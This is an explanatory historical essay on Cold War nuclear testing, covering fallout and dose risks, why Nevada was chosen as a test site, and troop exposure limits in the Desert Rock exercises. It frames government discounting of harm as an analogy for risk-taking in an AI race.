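# Soldiers and downwinders exposed to nuclear tests, and what their treatment suggests about risk-taking in an AI race

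## What were the tests, and what would it mean for a state to discount harm to its own people?

Between 1945 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than a thousand nuclear weapons on their own soil to learn whether new designs worked and what the explosions did to buildings, equipment, animals and troops. Until the early 1960s they exploded many of the weapons in the open air, which sometimes spread radioactive dust and debris, called fallout, hundreds of miles. The radiation reached soldiers who took part in the tests and civilians who lived where the wind carried the fallout. Americans call these soldiers atomic veterans and these civilians downwinders.

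The main American site on the mainland was the Nevada Test Site, about 1,375 square miles of desert and mountain northwest of Las Vegas. *Battlefield of the Cold War* (Fehner and Gosling, 2006), the US Department of Energy's history of the site, counts 120 tests there from 1951 through 1958 and a total of 928 by 1992. The main early Soviet site was Semipalatinsk, on the steppe of what is now Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out about 450 tests.

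Officials in both countries knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that radiation could kill, but they went ahead with the tests. One explanation is that each government feared falling behind the other, and so gave less weight to injuries among its own people than it would have without a rival. Checking this explanation requires knowing something about how fallout hurts people, and defining "less weight" so that evidence could prove the claim wrong.

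### The tests in order

The first nuclear explosion, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, three weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima. American testing then moved to the Marshall Islands in the Pacific. *U.S. Nuclear Testing from Project TRINITY to the PLOWSHARE Program* (Johnson, 1986), part of an official military history, lists 18 series of atmospheric tests between 1946 and 1963. By Johnson's account, the country apparently had only 13 nuclear weapons in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, far fewer than military planners thought a war with the Soviet Union would require.

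On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, at Semipalatinsk, earlier than most American officials had expected. In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, and by the end of the year American troops were fighting Chinese troops. In December 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that both developed American nuclear weapons and set the safety rules for testing them, established the Nevada test site. The first explosion there was on 27 January 1951. From 1951 to 1957 the military held exercises called Desert Rock alongside the tests.

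Fehner and Gosling judge that radioactivity beyond the site's boundary and growing public alarm eventually ended open-air testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They moved their tests underground, while France and China, which had not signed, still tested in the open air. The last explosion at Semipalatinsk was on 19 October 1989.

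### How an explosion makes fallout

Nuclear weapons get their energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms, and the largest also use fusion, the joining of light atoms. Simon, Bouville and Land explain in *Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests and Cancer Risks* that each split atom leaves two radioactive fragments on average. Neutrons from the explosion also make some of the surrounding material radioactive, and some of the uranium or plutonium remains unsplit. The fireball vaporizes this mixture and lifts it into the air. As the cloud cools, the vapor condenses into particles, which the wind carries away.

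The height of the explosion largely determines how much fallout lands nearby. A fireball that touches the ground draws up soil, and the radioactive vapor sticks to grains heavy enough to fall within minutes or hours. After a high burst, the particles are so fine that most drift for weeks or longer, spreading out and losing radioactivity before they land. For this reason, Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* treats particles scooped up from the ground as the significant fallout hazard. In Nevada, the AEC fired many weapons from steel towers a few hundred feet high, low enough for the fireball to engulf the tower and reach the desert floor.

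Two explosions at Bikini Atoll in 1946 showed the same effect with water instead of soil. Each released energy equal to 21 kilotons, or 21,000 tons, of TNT. The first weapon burst 520 feet above a fleet of target ships, and Johnson reports that crews had safely reboarded nearly all the surviving ships within a day. The second burst 90 feet under water and drenched the fleet in radioactive spray. For many days most of the ships were too contaminated for more than brief visits, and the task force commander soon gave up trying to clean them at Bikini.

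Fallout irradiates people from outside the body and from within. ACHRE's *What Is Ionizing Radiation?*, a primer from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the US presidential committee that examined secret radiation records and reported in October 1995, sorts the radiation by how far it travels:

- Gamma rays behave like weightless bullets. They come off particles lying on the ground or a roof and can pass right through a person.
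- Beta particles are fast electrons. They travel a shorter distance, and fallout that settles on skin can burn it.
- Alpha particles are heavy and slow. A sheet of paper stops them, but a source of them inside the body, such as a speck of plutonium, can do great damage to the cells around it.

People take in radioactive material by breathing dust and by eating and drinking. The best-known route is through milk. Iodine-131, a fission product, settles on pasture, and cows that eat the grass pass it into their milk. When people drink the milk, the iodine enters their thyroid glands. A child's thyroid is small, so the same amount of iodine gives each gram of tissue a larger dose.

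As a rule of thumb, the radiation from fresh fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so an hour outdoors soon after the cloud arrives can give a person a larger dose than a whole day outdoors the following week. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days and more than 99 percent in eight weeks. Because the radiation fades so quickly, simple precautions such as staying indoors or keeping fresh milk off the market for a while can prevent much of the dose, if someone tells people to take them.

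### How much radiation is a lot?

The records use several units because instruments measure a physical effect, while doctors care about a biological one. The roentgen measures the electric charge that X-rays or gamma rays create in air, which a meter can register directly. The rad measures energy absorbed per gram of tissue. The rem adjusts the rad for the kind of radiation. ACHRE's *How Do We Measure the Biological Effects of External Radiation?* gives the multipliers: 1 for gamma rays and beta particles, 5 to 20 for neutrons, and 20 for alpha particles. The modern unit, the sievert, equals 100 rem. For gamma rays, the main source of exposure from outside the body due to fallout, one roentgen is roughly one rad and one rem.

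An ordinary chest X-ray gives a patient about 0.01 rem. The average person in the United States receives about 0.62 rem a year from natural and human-made sources, according to Scientific American. The legal limit for American radiation workers is 5 rem a year, about eight times that average. The organizers of the Trinity test allowed participants the same 5 rem over two months.

Most people at the tests did not have their radiation dose measured at the time. A film badge, a piece of photographic film that darkens with exposure, records its wearer's dose. At Bikini, about 15 percent of participants had one, mainly those whom safety staff expected to be most exposed. Analysts later estimated doses for the rest from records, measurements of the surroundings and models, a method called dose reconstruction.

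### Radiation sickness and delayed harm

A cell damaged by radiation can repair itself, survive in altered form or die, according to CDC's *About Health Effects of Radiation*. Radiation can therefore cause two very different kinds of illness.

Radiation sickness occurs when a large dose to most of the body, usually received within minutes, kills large numbers of cells. CDC's *Acute Radiation Syndrome*, a brochure for physicians, puts the threshold at about 70 rad, though mild symptoms can appear from 30. According to ORISE, a US institute that trains doctors for radiation emergencies, a dose of 350 to 400 rad kills half of healthy young adults within 60 days if they are not treated. Test organizers who keep everyone well below the threshold prevent radiation sickness altogether.

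Delayed harm, mainly cancer, comes from altered cells that survive, and it appears years later. A higher dose makes the illness more likely but not more severe, so a cancer caused by 5 rem is as bad as one caused by 50. Radiation regulators generally assume that the added risk is proportional to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. This is called the linear no-threshold model.

The assumption has solid support at higher doses and weaker support at low ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quotes the main international advisory body on radiation protection as saying that cancer deaths among survivors of the atomic bombings rise in proportion to dose down to about 10 rad. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. Cells may also repair small amounts of damage better than the model implies, and many estimates lower the risk per rem at low doses to allow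 for this. However, the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that two large studies of radiation workers have so far found a linear relation for some cancers even at low doses. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to reconsider the model. The agency kept it in its draft rule of July 2026, saying that no agreed alternative is ready for use.

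Delayed harm is easy to overlook because the extra deaths are hard to distinguish from ordinary cancer deaths. A standard estimate is that 100 rem adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. If risk is proportional to dose, exposing 10,000 people to 1 rem each would cause about five extra deaths, spread over decades. An official watching for sickness in the weeks after a test would have seen none. At the 20 percent rate that the NRC cites for the US population, about 2,000 of the 10,000 would die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone could easily move that total by 40 in either direction. The five extra deaths would therefore be undetectable in the town's death records, and no family could know whether the test had caused their relative's death.

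### What discounting would mean

Suppose a state goes ahead with a test if

*B* > *w* × *H*

where *B* is the gain it expects, *H* is the harm it expects to its own people, and *w* is the weight it gives that harm. *B* and *H* are in the same units. A state discounts self-harm when rivalry pushes *w* below its usual value, meaning the weight the same state gives to similar harm when no rival is involved.

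Two other situations lead to the same decision. One is ignorance, in which officials give harm its full weight but estimate it too low. The other is justified sacrifice, in which they estimate the harm correctly and weigh it fully, but the gain is larger. The invented numbers below start from a test a state would ordinarily refuse. The true harm is 100 in every row.

| Case | Expected gain (*B*) | Harm as officials estimate it (*H*) | Weight (*w*) | Weighted harm | Go ahead? |
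|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 80 | 100 | 1 | 100 | No |
| Ignorance | 80 | 50 | 1 | 50 | Yes |
| Justified sacrifice | 120 | 100 | 1 | 100 | Yes |
| Discounting | 80 | 100 | 0.7 | 70 | Yes |

People downwind would experience the last three rows of the table the same way, since in each the bomb goes off and fallout reaches them. Rivalry can also be the reason for the sacrifice in the third row, because a dangerous enemy makes a better weapon more valuable. Showing that officials had the enemy in mind is therefore not enough to prove that they discounted harm to their own people. "Justified" here refers only to the state's own calculation of benefits and harms, and leaves open whether the people who were harmed had agreed to it or even knew about it.

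Governments put figures on the usual value of *w*. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports that the NRC's draft gives $5,200 per person-rem (one rem to one person) as an example of a reasonable limit on what a plant should spend to reduce exposure. With the risk estimate above, that comes to about $10 million for each death prevented. The same draft lists global competition in artificial intelligence among its reasons for urgency. It would generally keep the existing dose limits but stop requiring plants to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Supporters and critics of the draft disagree about whether this change lowers *w* or removes wasted effort.

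Three checks help tell the cases apart in the historical record. The first is what officials knew. If their own advisers had told them of the harm, ignorance can't explain their decisions. But an agency can keep its estimate of the harm low by not measuring it, so this check must also cover what officials could easily have found out.

We can also look at the alternatives a state had. If it knew that a safer option would give up a little of the gain and spare much of the harm, and it refused that option, it acted as if *w* were smaller than the gain it kept divided by the harm it could have spared. For example, if waiting two days for the wind to change gives up 2 units of gain and spares 10 units of harm, a state that will not wait has a *w* below 0.2. Trinity is a real but inconclusive case. Johnson records that the organizers settled on 16 July despite a forecast of better weather on the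 18th and 19th, because President Truman needed the result for the Potsdam conference with Britain and the Soviet Union. To estimate *w* from this decision, we would need to know what the result was worth at Potsdam and how much extra harm the organizers expected from the poorer weather. They did keep a detachment of about 150 men ready to evacuate nearby civilians, so *w* was not zero.

The last thing to check is how much weight officials gave the harm. Few wrote down a number, so the evidence is mostly indirect: the dose limits they set for soldiers compared with those for laboratory workers, the money and delay they accepted for protection, the warnings they issued or withheld, and the arguments they made to one another in private. A low weight would not show that rivalry was the cause, because secrecy, careerism or indifference to people in remote places could also lead to one. Separating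 these causes requires checking whether the weight changed as the rivalry did.

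## Why did the United States test in Nevada when it had islands in the Pacific?

The United States began testing nuclear weapons in Nevada because tests there were quicker and cheaper to arrange than tests in the Pacific, and because the Korean War might divert the ships and aircraft that Pacific tests needed. Officials expected fallout to reach some people nearby and judged the danger small. They reconsidered the choice in 1953 and 1955, after fallout had reached towns in Utah, and both times kept testing in Nevada.

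### The search for a site at home

In spring 1948 a military task force exploded three weapons at Enewetak, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. *Origins of the Nevada Test Site* (Fehner and Gosling, 2000) describes how the ships sailed a zigzag course behind a screen of destroyers because war with the Soviet Union seemed possible. The atoll was often cloudy and had complicated wind patterns. During the series, Admiral William Parsons, a veteran of the wartime bomb project, recommended looking for a site in the continental United States. He thought that testing at home might also persuade the public that the bomb was not so horrible.

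David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, was reluctant to test at home. He wrote in September 1948 that a domestic site would be easier to reach and might cost less, but would cause difficult problems with the public and perhaps with other countries. He added that a national emergency could change the size of those problems. Lilienthal was thinking more of politics than of injuries. Over the next two years, the AEC repeatedly returned to his point about a national emergency.

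The military then asked a Navy meteorologist, Captain Howard Hutchinson, whether the country had a suitable test site. Hutchinson concluded that tests on high towers over prepared ground, in the right weather, would harm nobody. He preferred the Southwest for its empty land and easier logistics, although the prevailing winds there would carry some fallout east over inhabited country. If the government could not accept that, he suggested testing on the Carolina coast, where the wind would carry the fallout out to sea. AEC officers flew over that coast and found people living on almost all the usable land. In March 1949 the Commission decided that a continental site was not desirable except in a national emergency.

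The first Soviet bomb, five months later, led President Truman to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. That made testing more urgent, but the AEC kept to that decision and planned its next series, Greenhouse, for Enewetak in spring 1951. The Korean War put that plan in doubt, and in summer 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered postponing Greenhouse to free its ships and crews. Norris Bradbury, director of the weapons design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, called it "almost fantastic" that the atoll might be unavailable just when weapons work should move fastest. Less than three weeks after the war began, Gordon Dean, the AEC's new chairman, told the Defense Department that a national emergency was now at least possible and asked for a new search.

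Within a week AEC and military planners had five candidate sites. For the three the military already controlled, they estimated how many people lived downwind within 125 miles, the area they might have to evacuate on ten hours' notice.

| Candidate | People downwind within 125 miles | Planners' reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas Bombing and Gunnery Range, Nevada | 4,100, not counting Las Vegas | Las Vegas, if the tests took place in the south of the range |
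| White Sands range, New Mexico | More than 15,000 | A change of wind could endanger El Paso |
| Dugway–Wendover range, Utah | More than 350,000 | Close to Salt Lake City |
| North Carolina coast | – | No government land; far from Los Alamos |
| Texas Gulf coast | – | No government land; far from Los Alamos; winds blow onshore |

Nevada was by far the safest of the three deserts by this measure, but the figure of 4,100 was for tests in the northwest of the range. The AEC's contractor preferred an area in the south. It was closer to an airfield and building supplies, and hills hid it from public roads. This area was only about 65 miles from Las Vegas.

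### The meeting at Los Alamos

On 1 August 1950 a group of experts, among them the physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller, met at Los Alamos to discuss the danger that nuclear tests in Nevada would pose to people nearby. They marked off a half-circle 100 miles in radius, north and east of a line from Las Vegas to Tonopah, and concluded that a 25-kiloton bomb exploded on a tower would not give anyone outside that area more than the allowed "emergency tolerance dose". The conclusion did not cover people living inside it. The abstract of Los Alamos National Lab's *Discussion of radiological hazards associated with a continental test site* puts the dose at 6 to 12 roentgens.

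Under the experts' conditions, meteorologists would choose the test days and would have to predict with 99.9 percent accuracy that no rain would fall near the explosion for ten hours afterward. Fermi suggested warning people whose doses might approach the upper limit to stay indoors and take showers. Fehner and Gosling quote the group's description of the remaining risk, which was not that anyone would be killed or hurt, but that people would receive "perhaps a little more radiation than medical authorities say is absolutely safe".

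Almost six months before the first Nevada test, the AEC's advisers expected fallout to leave the site and thought some people might receive more than the safe amount of radiation. They do not seem to have expected anyone to fall ill. By the modern estimate, a dose of 6 to 12 rem would cause one extra cancer death for every 170 to 330 people exposed, but officials in 1950 had no such figure. An official who relied on the advisers could have taken any harm fully into account and still approved the tests, because he would have expected almost none.

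The group also treated 25 kilotons as a starting point. Testers could use a bomb of that size to learn how cautious the estimate was, then judge the danger from larger ones. In November 1950 Los Alamos test officials reported no foreseeable radiation hazard at 25 kilotons and perhaps none at 50. In April 1953 the AEC fired a 43-kiloton bomb from a tower.

### What Truman approved

Truman put off a decision in August. In September the Joint Chiefs found they could spare the ships for Greenhouse, which ended the shortage that had revived the search for a continental site. The AEC kept pressing for one anyway, because it expected testing to become permanent and did not want to depend again on one distant atoll. Dean persuaded Truman on 25 October, as Chinese troops prepared to enter the war.

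The National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1950), which Truman approved on 18 December, gives the official reasons. The council wanted a site where a few relatively small explosions could be carried out safely, with "minimum non-productive cost in time, effort and money", and preferably within two or three months. Its criteria were, in order, easy access from Los Alamos, good communications, adequate radiological safety, fairly regular ground and economy. On safety, the council assured Truman that weather and sparse population would keep some of the most urgent tests "well within acceptable limits", and that experts would examine each test. It gave him no dose figures and did not pass on the Los Alamos group's remark about a little more radiation than was absolutely safe.

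The council rejected the other two deserts because they were somewhat less safe. It rejected the Carolina coast because it was far from Los Alamos and lacked government land, even though Hutchinson had suggested it to keep fallout off inhabited country. The council may have put convenience ahead of lower exposure, but the coast had other drawbacks. The AEC would have had to move many people away, and Hutchinson thought the weather there would be suitable only 20 to 30 percent of the time for two-thirds of the year, compared with 40 percent in the Southwest.

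The council also told Truman that, even with Nevada, the country would need Enewetak, the Alaskan island of Amchitka or somewhere equally remote for tests that might be unacceptably hazardous in the United States. Some of these remote places had inhabitants. The United States had moved 142 islanders off Enewetak to make room for its tests. In March 1954 Bravo, a 15-megaton explosion at Bikini, gave 82 people on another atoll, Rongelap, estimated doses of 100 to 125 roentgens. Testing in the Pacific could therefore protect Americans while harming other people.

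The military first planned to set off two 20-kiloton explosions just below the ground at Amchitka, because they could throw up too much contaminated dust for a less remote site. According to Fehner and Gosling, the military came to doubt that Amchitka was practical and in February 1951 asked to hold ground-level tests in Nevada instead. The AEC refused at first, then agreed to two explosions of about one kiloton.

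Testing in Nevada gave the AEC the speed it wanted. In November 1950 Los Alamos had noticed possible flaws in the Greenhouse designs, and it needed trial explosions before the spring. The first explosion came 40 days after Truman approved the site. The testers fired five bombs in ten days for about $2 million, while Greenhouse took dozens of ships and some 6,000 people. The Joint Chiefs objected to the largest of the five, apparently because they had promised Truman no big tests in Nevada. Dean defended the test, and Truman allowed it.

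### The extra bomb of 1953

On 19 May 1953 a Nevada test called Harry dropped fallout on St. George, a town in southwestern Utah. Two days later the commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission asked Alvin Graves, the test director, how he decided when to fire. According to the minutes, *Meeting No. 865* (1953), Graves would not fire if high-altitude winds blew toward St. George, if forecasters expected rain near the site or along the cloud's path, or if the winds would focus the blast on Las Vegas. Nobody had written these rules down, but Graves said the testers followed them rigidly.

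Two commissioners, Henry Smyth and Eugene Zuckert, remarked that towns had escaped serious fallout partly through luck. Graves agreed, as did John Bugher, the head of the AEC's biology and medicine division. Bugher said that if heavy rain brought a fresh cloud down on Salt Lake City, the AEC could only keep people indoors. Marion Boyer, the general manager, asked whether the testers took more chances when they were behind schedule. Graves said they did not, but acknowledged that they might make mistakes in judgment at the end of a tiring series. The same month, an internal committee reported that luck had helped keep fallout in nearby towns within the limits.

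The next day the commissioners discussed a bomb that Los Alamos wanted to add to the series. They expected it to yield 70 kilotons, more than any earlier Nevada test and more than the 50-kiloton ceiling the internal committee had just recommended for bombs exploded in the air. Los Alamos wanted to check the design before Castle, a Pacific series planned for the following spring at a cost of more than $100 million.

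Zuckert argued that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to be ready to study an alternative to Nevada. With the public already worried about St. George, dead livestock and strange weather, he said, a "single illogical and unforeseeable incident" could end testing in the United States. The AEC's *Meeting No. 866* (1953) shows that he and Smyth asked General Kenneth Fields, who ran the weapons division, how dangerous the large yield was, whether the test had to take place immediately, and how much money and time it would take to move it to Enewetak. Smyth saw no great danger, because the bomb would explode high up and the testers could wait for exactly the right weather. He was more worried about public relations.

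Zuckert was also uneasy about what President Eisenhower knew. The AEC had asked him to release nuclear material for the test without saying in its letter how large the explosion would be or what dangers it might pose. Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy, at first recommended refusing, but changed his mind when Dean argued that canceling the test could delay Castle. Eisenhower approved, but Fehner and Gosling quote his complaint: "I don't like to have the time element argued in such a case."

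The bomb was tested in Nevada because of the schedule, but the testers did wait for better weather. They postponed the test on 31 May because of heavy cloud. On 2 June they postponed it again, with the bomber already in the air, because rain over Salt Lake City had become more likely and the wind was turning toward the city. The bomb, called Climax, exploded on 4 June with a yield of 61 kilotons. It caused much less fallout outside the site than Harry had, and the results allowed the AEC to cancel a test series planned for Nevada that autumn.

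After Climax, the AEC delayed further activity at the site for months while a committee reviewed its future. The committee, which included Graves and Bradbury, who both depended on the site for their work, found that no other continental site they knew of was as good. It also proposed limits on yield and a ban on marginal shots. The Commission's medical advisers wanted no more than ten tests a year. In June 1954 the Commission adopted the committee's safety rules but did not limit the number of tests.

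The rules had some effect. Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, cited them the next day when he turned down a military request to explode more than ten kilotons at ground level. For the next series, called Teapot, the AEC put its largest bombs on 500-foot towers that cost about $154,000 each, although 300-foot towers would have cost $101,000.

### Sixty or ninety days

Teapot began in February 1955 with long delays. Unsuitable winds held up Turk, one of its larger tests, for almost three weeks. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, flew out to watch it but went home before it took place. On 21 February he wrote to Strauss that, according to a weather scientist, only about one day in 25 met all the rules. Congress had supported a continental site because it was expected to save time, so Anderson asked whether the AEC should test only very small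 devices in Nevada and test the rest in the Pacific. He added that he did not want to take any real risk with public health.

The commissioners discussed his letter two days later, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1062* (1955) includes a transcript. Strauss said that if the choice were his alone, he would put the two large bombs "on a ship and go out to Eniwetok". Thomas Murray, another commissioner, asked how long that would take. Strauss guessed 60 or 90 days, and said that at the present rate it might take as long to fire them in Nevada.

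His colleagues disagreed. Willard Libby feared that moving to the Pacific would set the weapons program back a lot. When Strauss suggested flying the bombs out, Libby objected that the AEC could not put the troops on the plane. Murray did not believe the move would happen in 30 or 60 days. He was willing to look for another site, perhaps in Alaska, but he wanted nothing to interfere with the current series.

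They also talked about the people downwind. Strauss described St. George as a place the testers "apparently always plaster". Libby said people had to learn to live with the facts of life, and fallout was one of them. Strauss replied that this was all right if you didn't live next door to it, and Kenneth Nichols, the general manager, added, "Or live under it." Libby said later that he did not want radioactivity falling on people's necks. Strauss said he had always feared an incident that would set the AEC back with the public for a long time.

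As these men saw it, moving the large bombs would take time and money and disrupt the troop exercises. Keeping them in Nevada would expose people there and in Utah to more fallout, and might provoke a public reaction that closed the site. They had figures for yields, days and wind angles, but nobody in the discussion estimated how many people might become ill. Their fear of a public reaction protected people downwind to some extent. It gave the AEC a strong reason to prevent burns and radiation sickness, which everyone would notice, but a much weaker reason to prevent delayed harm.

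If Strauss was right about the delay, staying in Nevada saved almost no time, and even a small expected harm to people downwind should have been reason enough to leave. If Murray and Libby were right, staying saved months. Because they disagreed about the delay, we cannot tell from their choices how much weight each man gave to the harm. Tests in the Pacific were sometimes delayed too, and Strauss himself recalled that the second Castle test had waited two or three weeks.

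The large bombs stayed in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1063* (1955) records Nichols reporting on 1 March that General Fields planned to fire Turk the next morning if the forecast held, and that the shot might drop slight fallout on the St. George area, well within the safety limits. The commissioners told Fields to follow the approved rules and approved a reply to Anderson in which Strauss wrote that it was too early in the series to judge. Turk went off on 7 March, and Fehner and Gosling conclude that the fallout measured during Teapot tended to vindicate the stricter rules.

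## How close to the explosions were American soldiers placed, and who set the limits?

In November 1951 American soldiers watched a nuclear explosion in Nevada from seven miles away. By March 1953 others were in trenches two miles from the bomb, and a few volunteer officers soon went as close as about one mile. At first the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set the safety limits for these troops. In 1952 it let the military bring them closer, although its medical director objected, and for 1953 it let the Defense Department set the limits. The department allowed each soldier 6 roentgens of radiation, while the staff who ran the tests could receive 3.9.

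The military wanted soldiers to practice fighting on a nuclear battlefield and to lose their fear of radiation. At least 40,000 men took part in eight Desert Rock exercises, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brass Wanted to ‘Erase’ Soldiers’ Fear of Radiation*. The safety rules seem to have prevented radiation sickness, but they gave less protection against delayed harm. So few men wore film badges in 1953 that nobody can say how many exceeded the radiation limits.

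### How an exercise worked

The first exercise, Desert Rock I, took place on 1 November 1951 at a test called Dog. Its fighting unit was a battalion of 1,095 men, mostly paratroopers from Kentucky. In the scenario the planners gave them, recorded in the Department of the Army's *Exercise Desert Rock I*, an enemy had landed on the northwest coast and pushed the US Army back into southern California and Nevada. The Army would drop an atomic bomb on the enemy's front line and attack.

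In *Analysis of Radiation Exposure for Military Participants*, Barrett (1987) reconstructs what the men did. In the two weeks before the test, weapons specialists briefed them on nuclear explosions. The men dug foxholes 3,500 yards from ground zero, the point directly below the explosion, and rehearsed the attack. On the last afternoon they attached film badges to their equipment, left it in place and went back to camp. By 6:30 the next morning they were at an observation point seven miles from ground zero, where they sat on the ground facing away from it. At 7:30 a 21-kiloton bomb exploded about 1,400 feet up. Three seconds after the flash, the men could turn to look at the fireball, but they had to stay seated until the shock wave passed.

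Monitors then surveyed the area by helicopter and jeep and found that radiation exceeded 1 roentgen per hour only within about 350 yards of ground zero. Trucks took the battalion to its foxholes, and soon after 9:00 it attacked on foot in 15 columns. Four monitors walked ahead of each column, with orders to stop it at 1 roentgen per hour. An hour later the men were 500 yards from ground zero. They looked at damaged equipment, and monitors checked the men with meters before they boarded the trucks. A safety unit was ready to decontaminate men and vehicles, but the meters showed only natural background radiation. Barrett estimates the battalion's average dose at no more than 0.08 rem, about what an American ordinarily receives in seven weeks.

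On 22 April 1952, about 1,700 soldiers waited for a test called Charlie in trenches five feet deep, 7,000 yards (four miles) from ground zero. Two minutes before the explosion, they knelt, covered their faces and leaned against the front wall. Fehner and Gosling quote a description comparing the heat to opening the door of a blast furnace. The shock wave arrived 21 seconds after the explosion, and for a minute or so the dust hid everything more than a yard away. After monitors had checked the ground, buses carried the men to about two miles from the target. From there they attacked on foot, coming within 160 meters of ground zero.

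The same bomb's heat and radiation were both lethal to sheep tethered in the open at 900 yards, while at 2,000 yards the heat caused only first-degree burns. Soldiers in a trench at 7,000 yards had a wide margin against immediate injury from heat or radiation.

### Training and fear

Military planners expected armies to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and they wanted to know whether troops could attack across ground that a bomb had just hit. The Soviet army also tested this in an exercise at Totskoye in 1954.

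According to *The Atomic Crucible* (Billard, 2024), Army and Air Force leaders believed the atomic bomb would soon make landings from the sea obsolete, which threatened the US Marine Corps's future. The Marines used Desert Rock to develop another way of fighting, in which helicopters carried scattered troops to an objective right after a nuclear strike. Some of the demand for these exercises therefore came from competition among the American services, as well as from fear of the Soviet Union.

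The other purpose was psychological. Military leaders thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left soldiers with an exaggerated fear of radiation. The Los Angeles Times quotes declassified Pentagon papers in which officials proposed to give the troops "an emotional vaccination". A February 1953 briefing paper described the aim as removing "folklore and superstition" about atomic explosions from the troops' minds, after which they would influence others in the services. The leaders considered this essential because they believed nuclear war with the Soviet Union could begin at any time.

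At least one participant, Captain Richard Taffe, took the message to the public. In *I'm Not Afraid of the A-Bomb*, he wrote that he had walked through a bombed area without getting burned, becoming radioactive or becoming sterile. His list did not include cancer, which he could not have ruled out so soon.

Psychologists from the Human Resources Research Office (HumRRO), which did research for the Army, studied whether the exercises changed soldiers' emotional reactions to atomic dangers. They found that these reactions "were not changed appreciably", and that questions about ordinary combat upset the men more. The National Interest's *No Longer Classified* reports that HumRRO doubted whether the exercises were worth their cost. The Pentagon went ahead with the 1953 exercise anyway, and researchers again found little effect.

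In 1957 HumRRO tested soldiers' performance instead of their feelings. Immediately after the Galileo explosion, soldiers took apart and reassembled rifles, then went through an infiltration course. The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon agency that later compiled the histories of the tests, concluded from badge records that only 110 of the 167 men scheduled for the study took part. *The Bomb Tests*, by the presidential advisory committee ACHRE, counts six activities at the tests that would qualify as research on human subjects today. Officials at the time clearly treated only two of them that way: the experiments on officer volunteers and a study of whether the flash temporarily blinded people.

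HumRRO's results weaken the case for putting troops so close. If a nearby explosion barely changed soldiers' fear, the main remaining benefit was training, and much of that was possible from farther back. At the 1953 Encore test, for example, about 2,475 soldiers watched from 5.8 miles away, then marched or flew to their objectives. Officers may still have thought a trench close to the bomb made the training more realistic.

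### Who moved the troops closer

The AEC kept its own test staff at least seven miles from an explosion. According to ACHRE, the AEC usually limited workers to 3 roentgens in 13 weeks, a standard it took from a private committee of radiation experts. In 1951 Los Alamos asked Shields Warren, the director of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, for "official but unpublicized authority" to allow test staff up to 3.9 roentgens. Warren agreed, but told the laboratory that his division "does not look lightly upon radiation excesses".

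Early in 1952 the Defense Department asked to station troops 7,000 yards from ground zero. The AEC's weapons division was willing, but Warren opposed the request on safety grounds. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, told the department that the Commission "would enter no objection" if the military took proper precautions. Soldiers could now be about four miles from a bomb, while the AEC's own staff had to stay seven miles away.

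After the 1952 exercise, reviewers in the AEC's weapons division generally supported the maneuvers, but they questioned whether it was wise to depart from the agency's standard and raised the possibility of "delayed" casualties. The AEC therefore had warnings from two of its divisions before the military loosened the limits again.

The Defense Department then ordered a study of how close troops could safely be to an explosion in peacetime. The December 1952 report recommended a higher dose limit for soldiers than for AEC staff, because soldiers would encounter radiation "very infrequently". It said that nobody had proved even small doses harmless, but that there was no evidence of injury within certain limits.

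The argument about frequency has some merit. An AEC worker limited to 3 roentgens every 13 weeks could receive 12 in a year and another 12 the next year. A soldier who attended one test series with a limit of 6 could receive only 6. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, the soldier's limit allowed half the risk that the worker's allowed in one year. The soldiers' higher limit is therefore weak evidence that the military cared less about cancer in soldiers. The distances are harder to defend this way, because a bomb that misses its target or explodes with unexpected force is just as dangerous to someone who is there only once.

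The Defense Department also asked for full responsibility for the safety of its troops in Nevada. The AEC kept general control of safety at the site but let the department set the rules for troops in the maneuver areas, reasoning that only the military could decide what hazards its training required. The AEC warned that an operation exceeding the AEC's limits might become hazardous, and asked for a copy of the safety plan so it would know how far the exercise exceeded them.

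For the 1953 test series, the Army limited soldiers' exposure to 6 roentgens. No more than 3 of these could be prompt radiation, which comes directly from the explosion rather than from fallout or radioactive soil. *Operation UPSHOT-KNOTHOLE*, a history of the series by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the Army's limit as subject to approval by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), so the AEC may have kept a formal veto. The same history gives the limit for test staff as 3.9 roentgens for the series and describes it as the ordinary occupational limit of the time, whereas the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) describes it as an exception to a limit of 3.

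The officer volunteers had looser rules. They calculated how close they could safely be themselves, and watched from that spot. They were allowed up to 10 roentgens at one test and 25 over the exercise, though the rules included a statement that these exposures were not intended to injure them.

Other officials and allies wanted different limits. Brigadier General James Cooney thought the military should accept 100 roentgens in a single exposure, enough to make some people sick. Britain and Canada urged a limit of 0.9 roentgens a week. A soldier who received his 6 roentgens in one morning would get more than six times that amount. The AEC objected that such a low limit would make testing in Nevada impractical.

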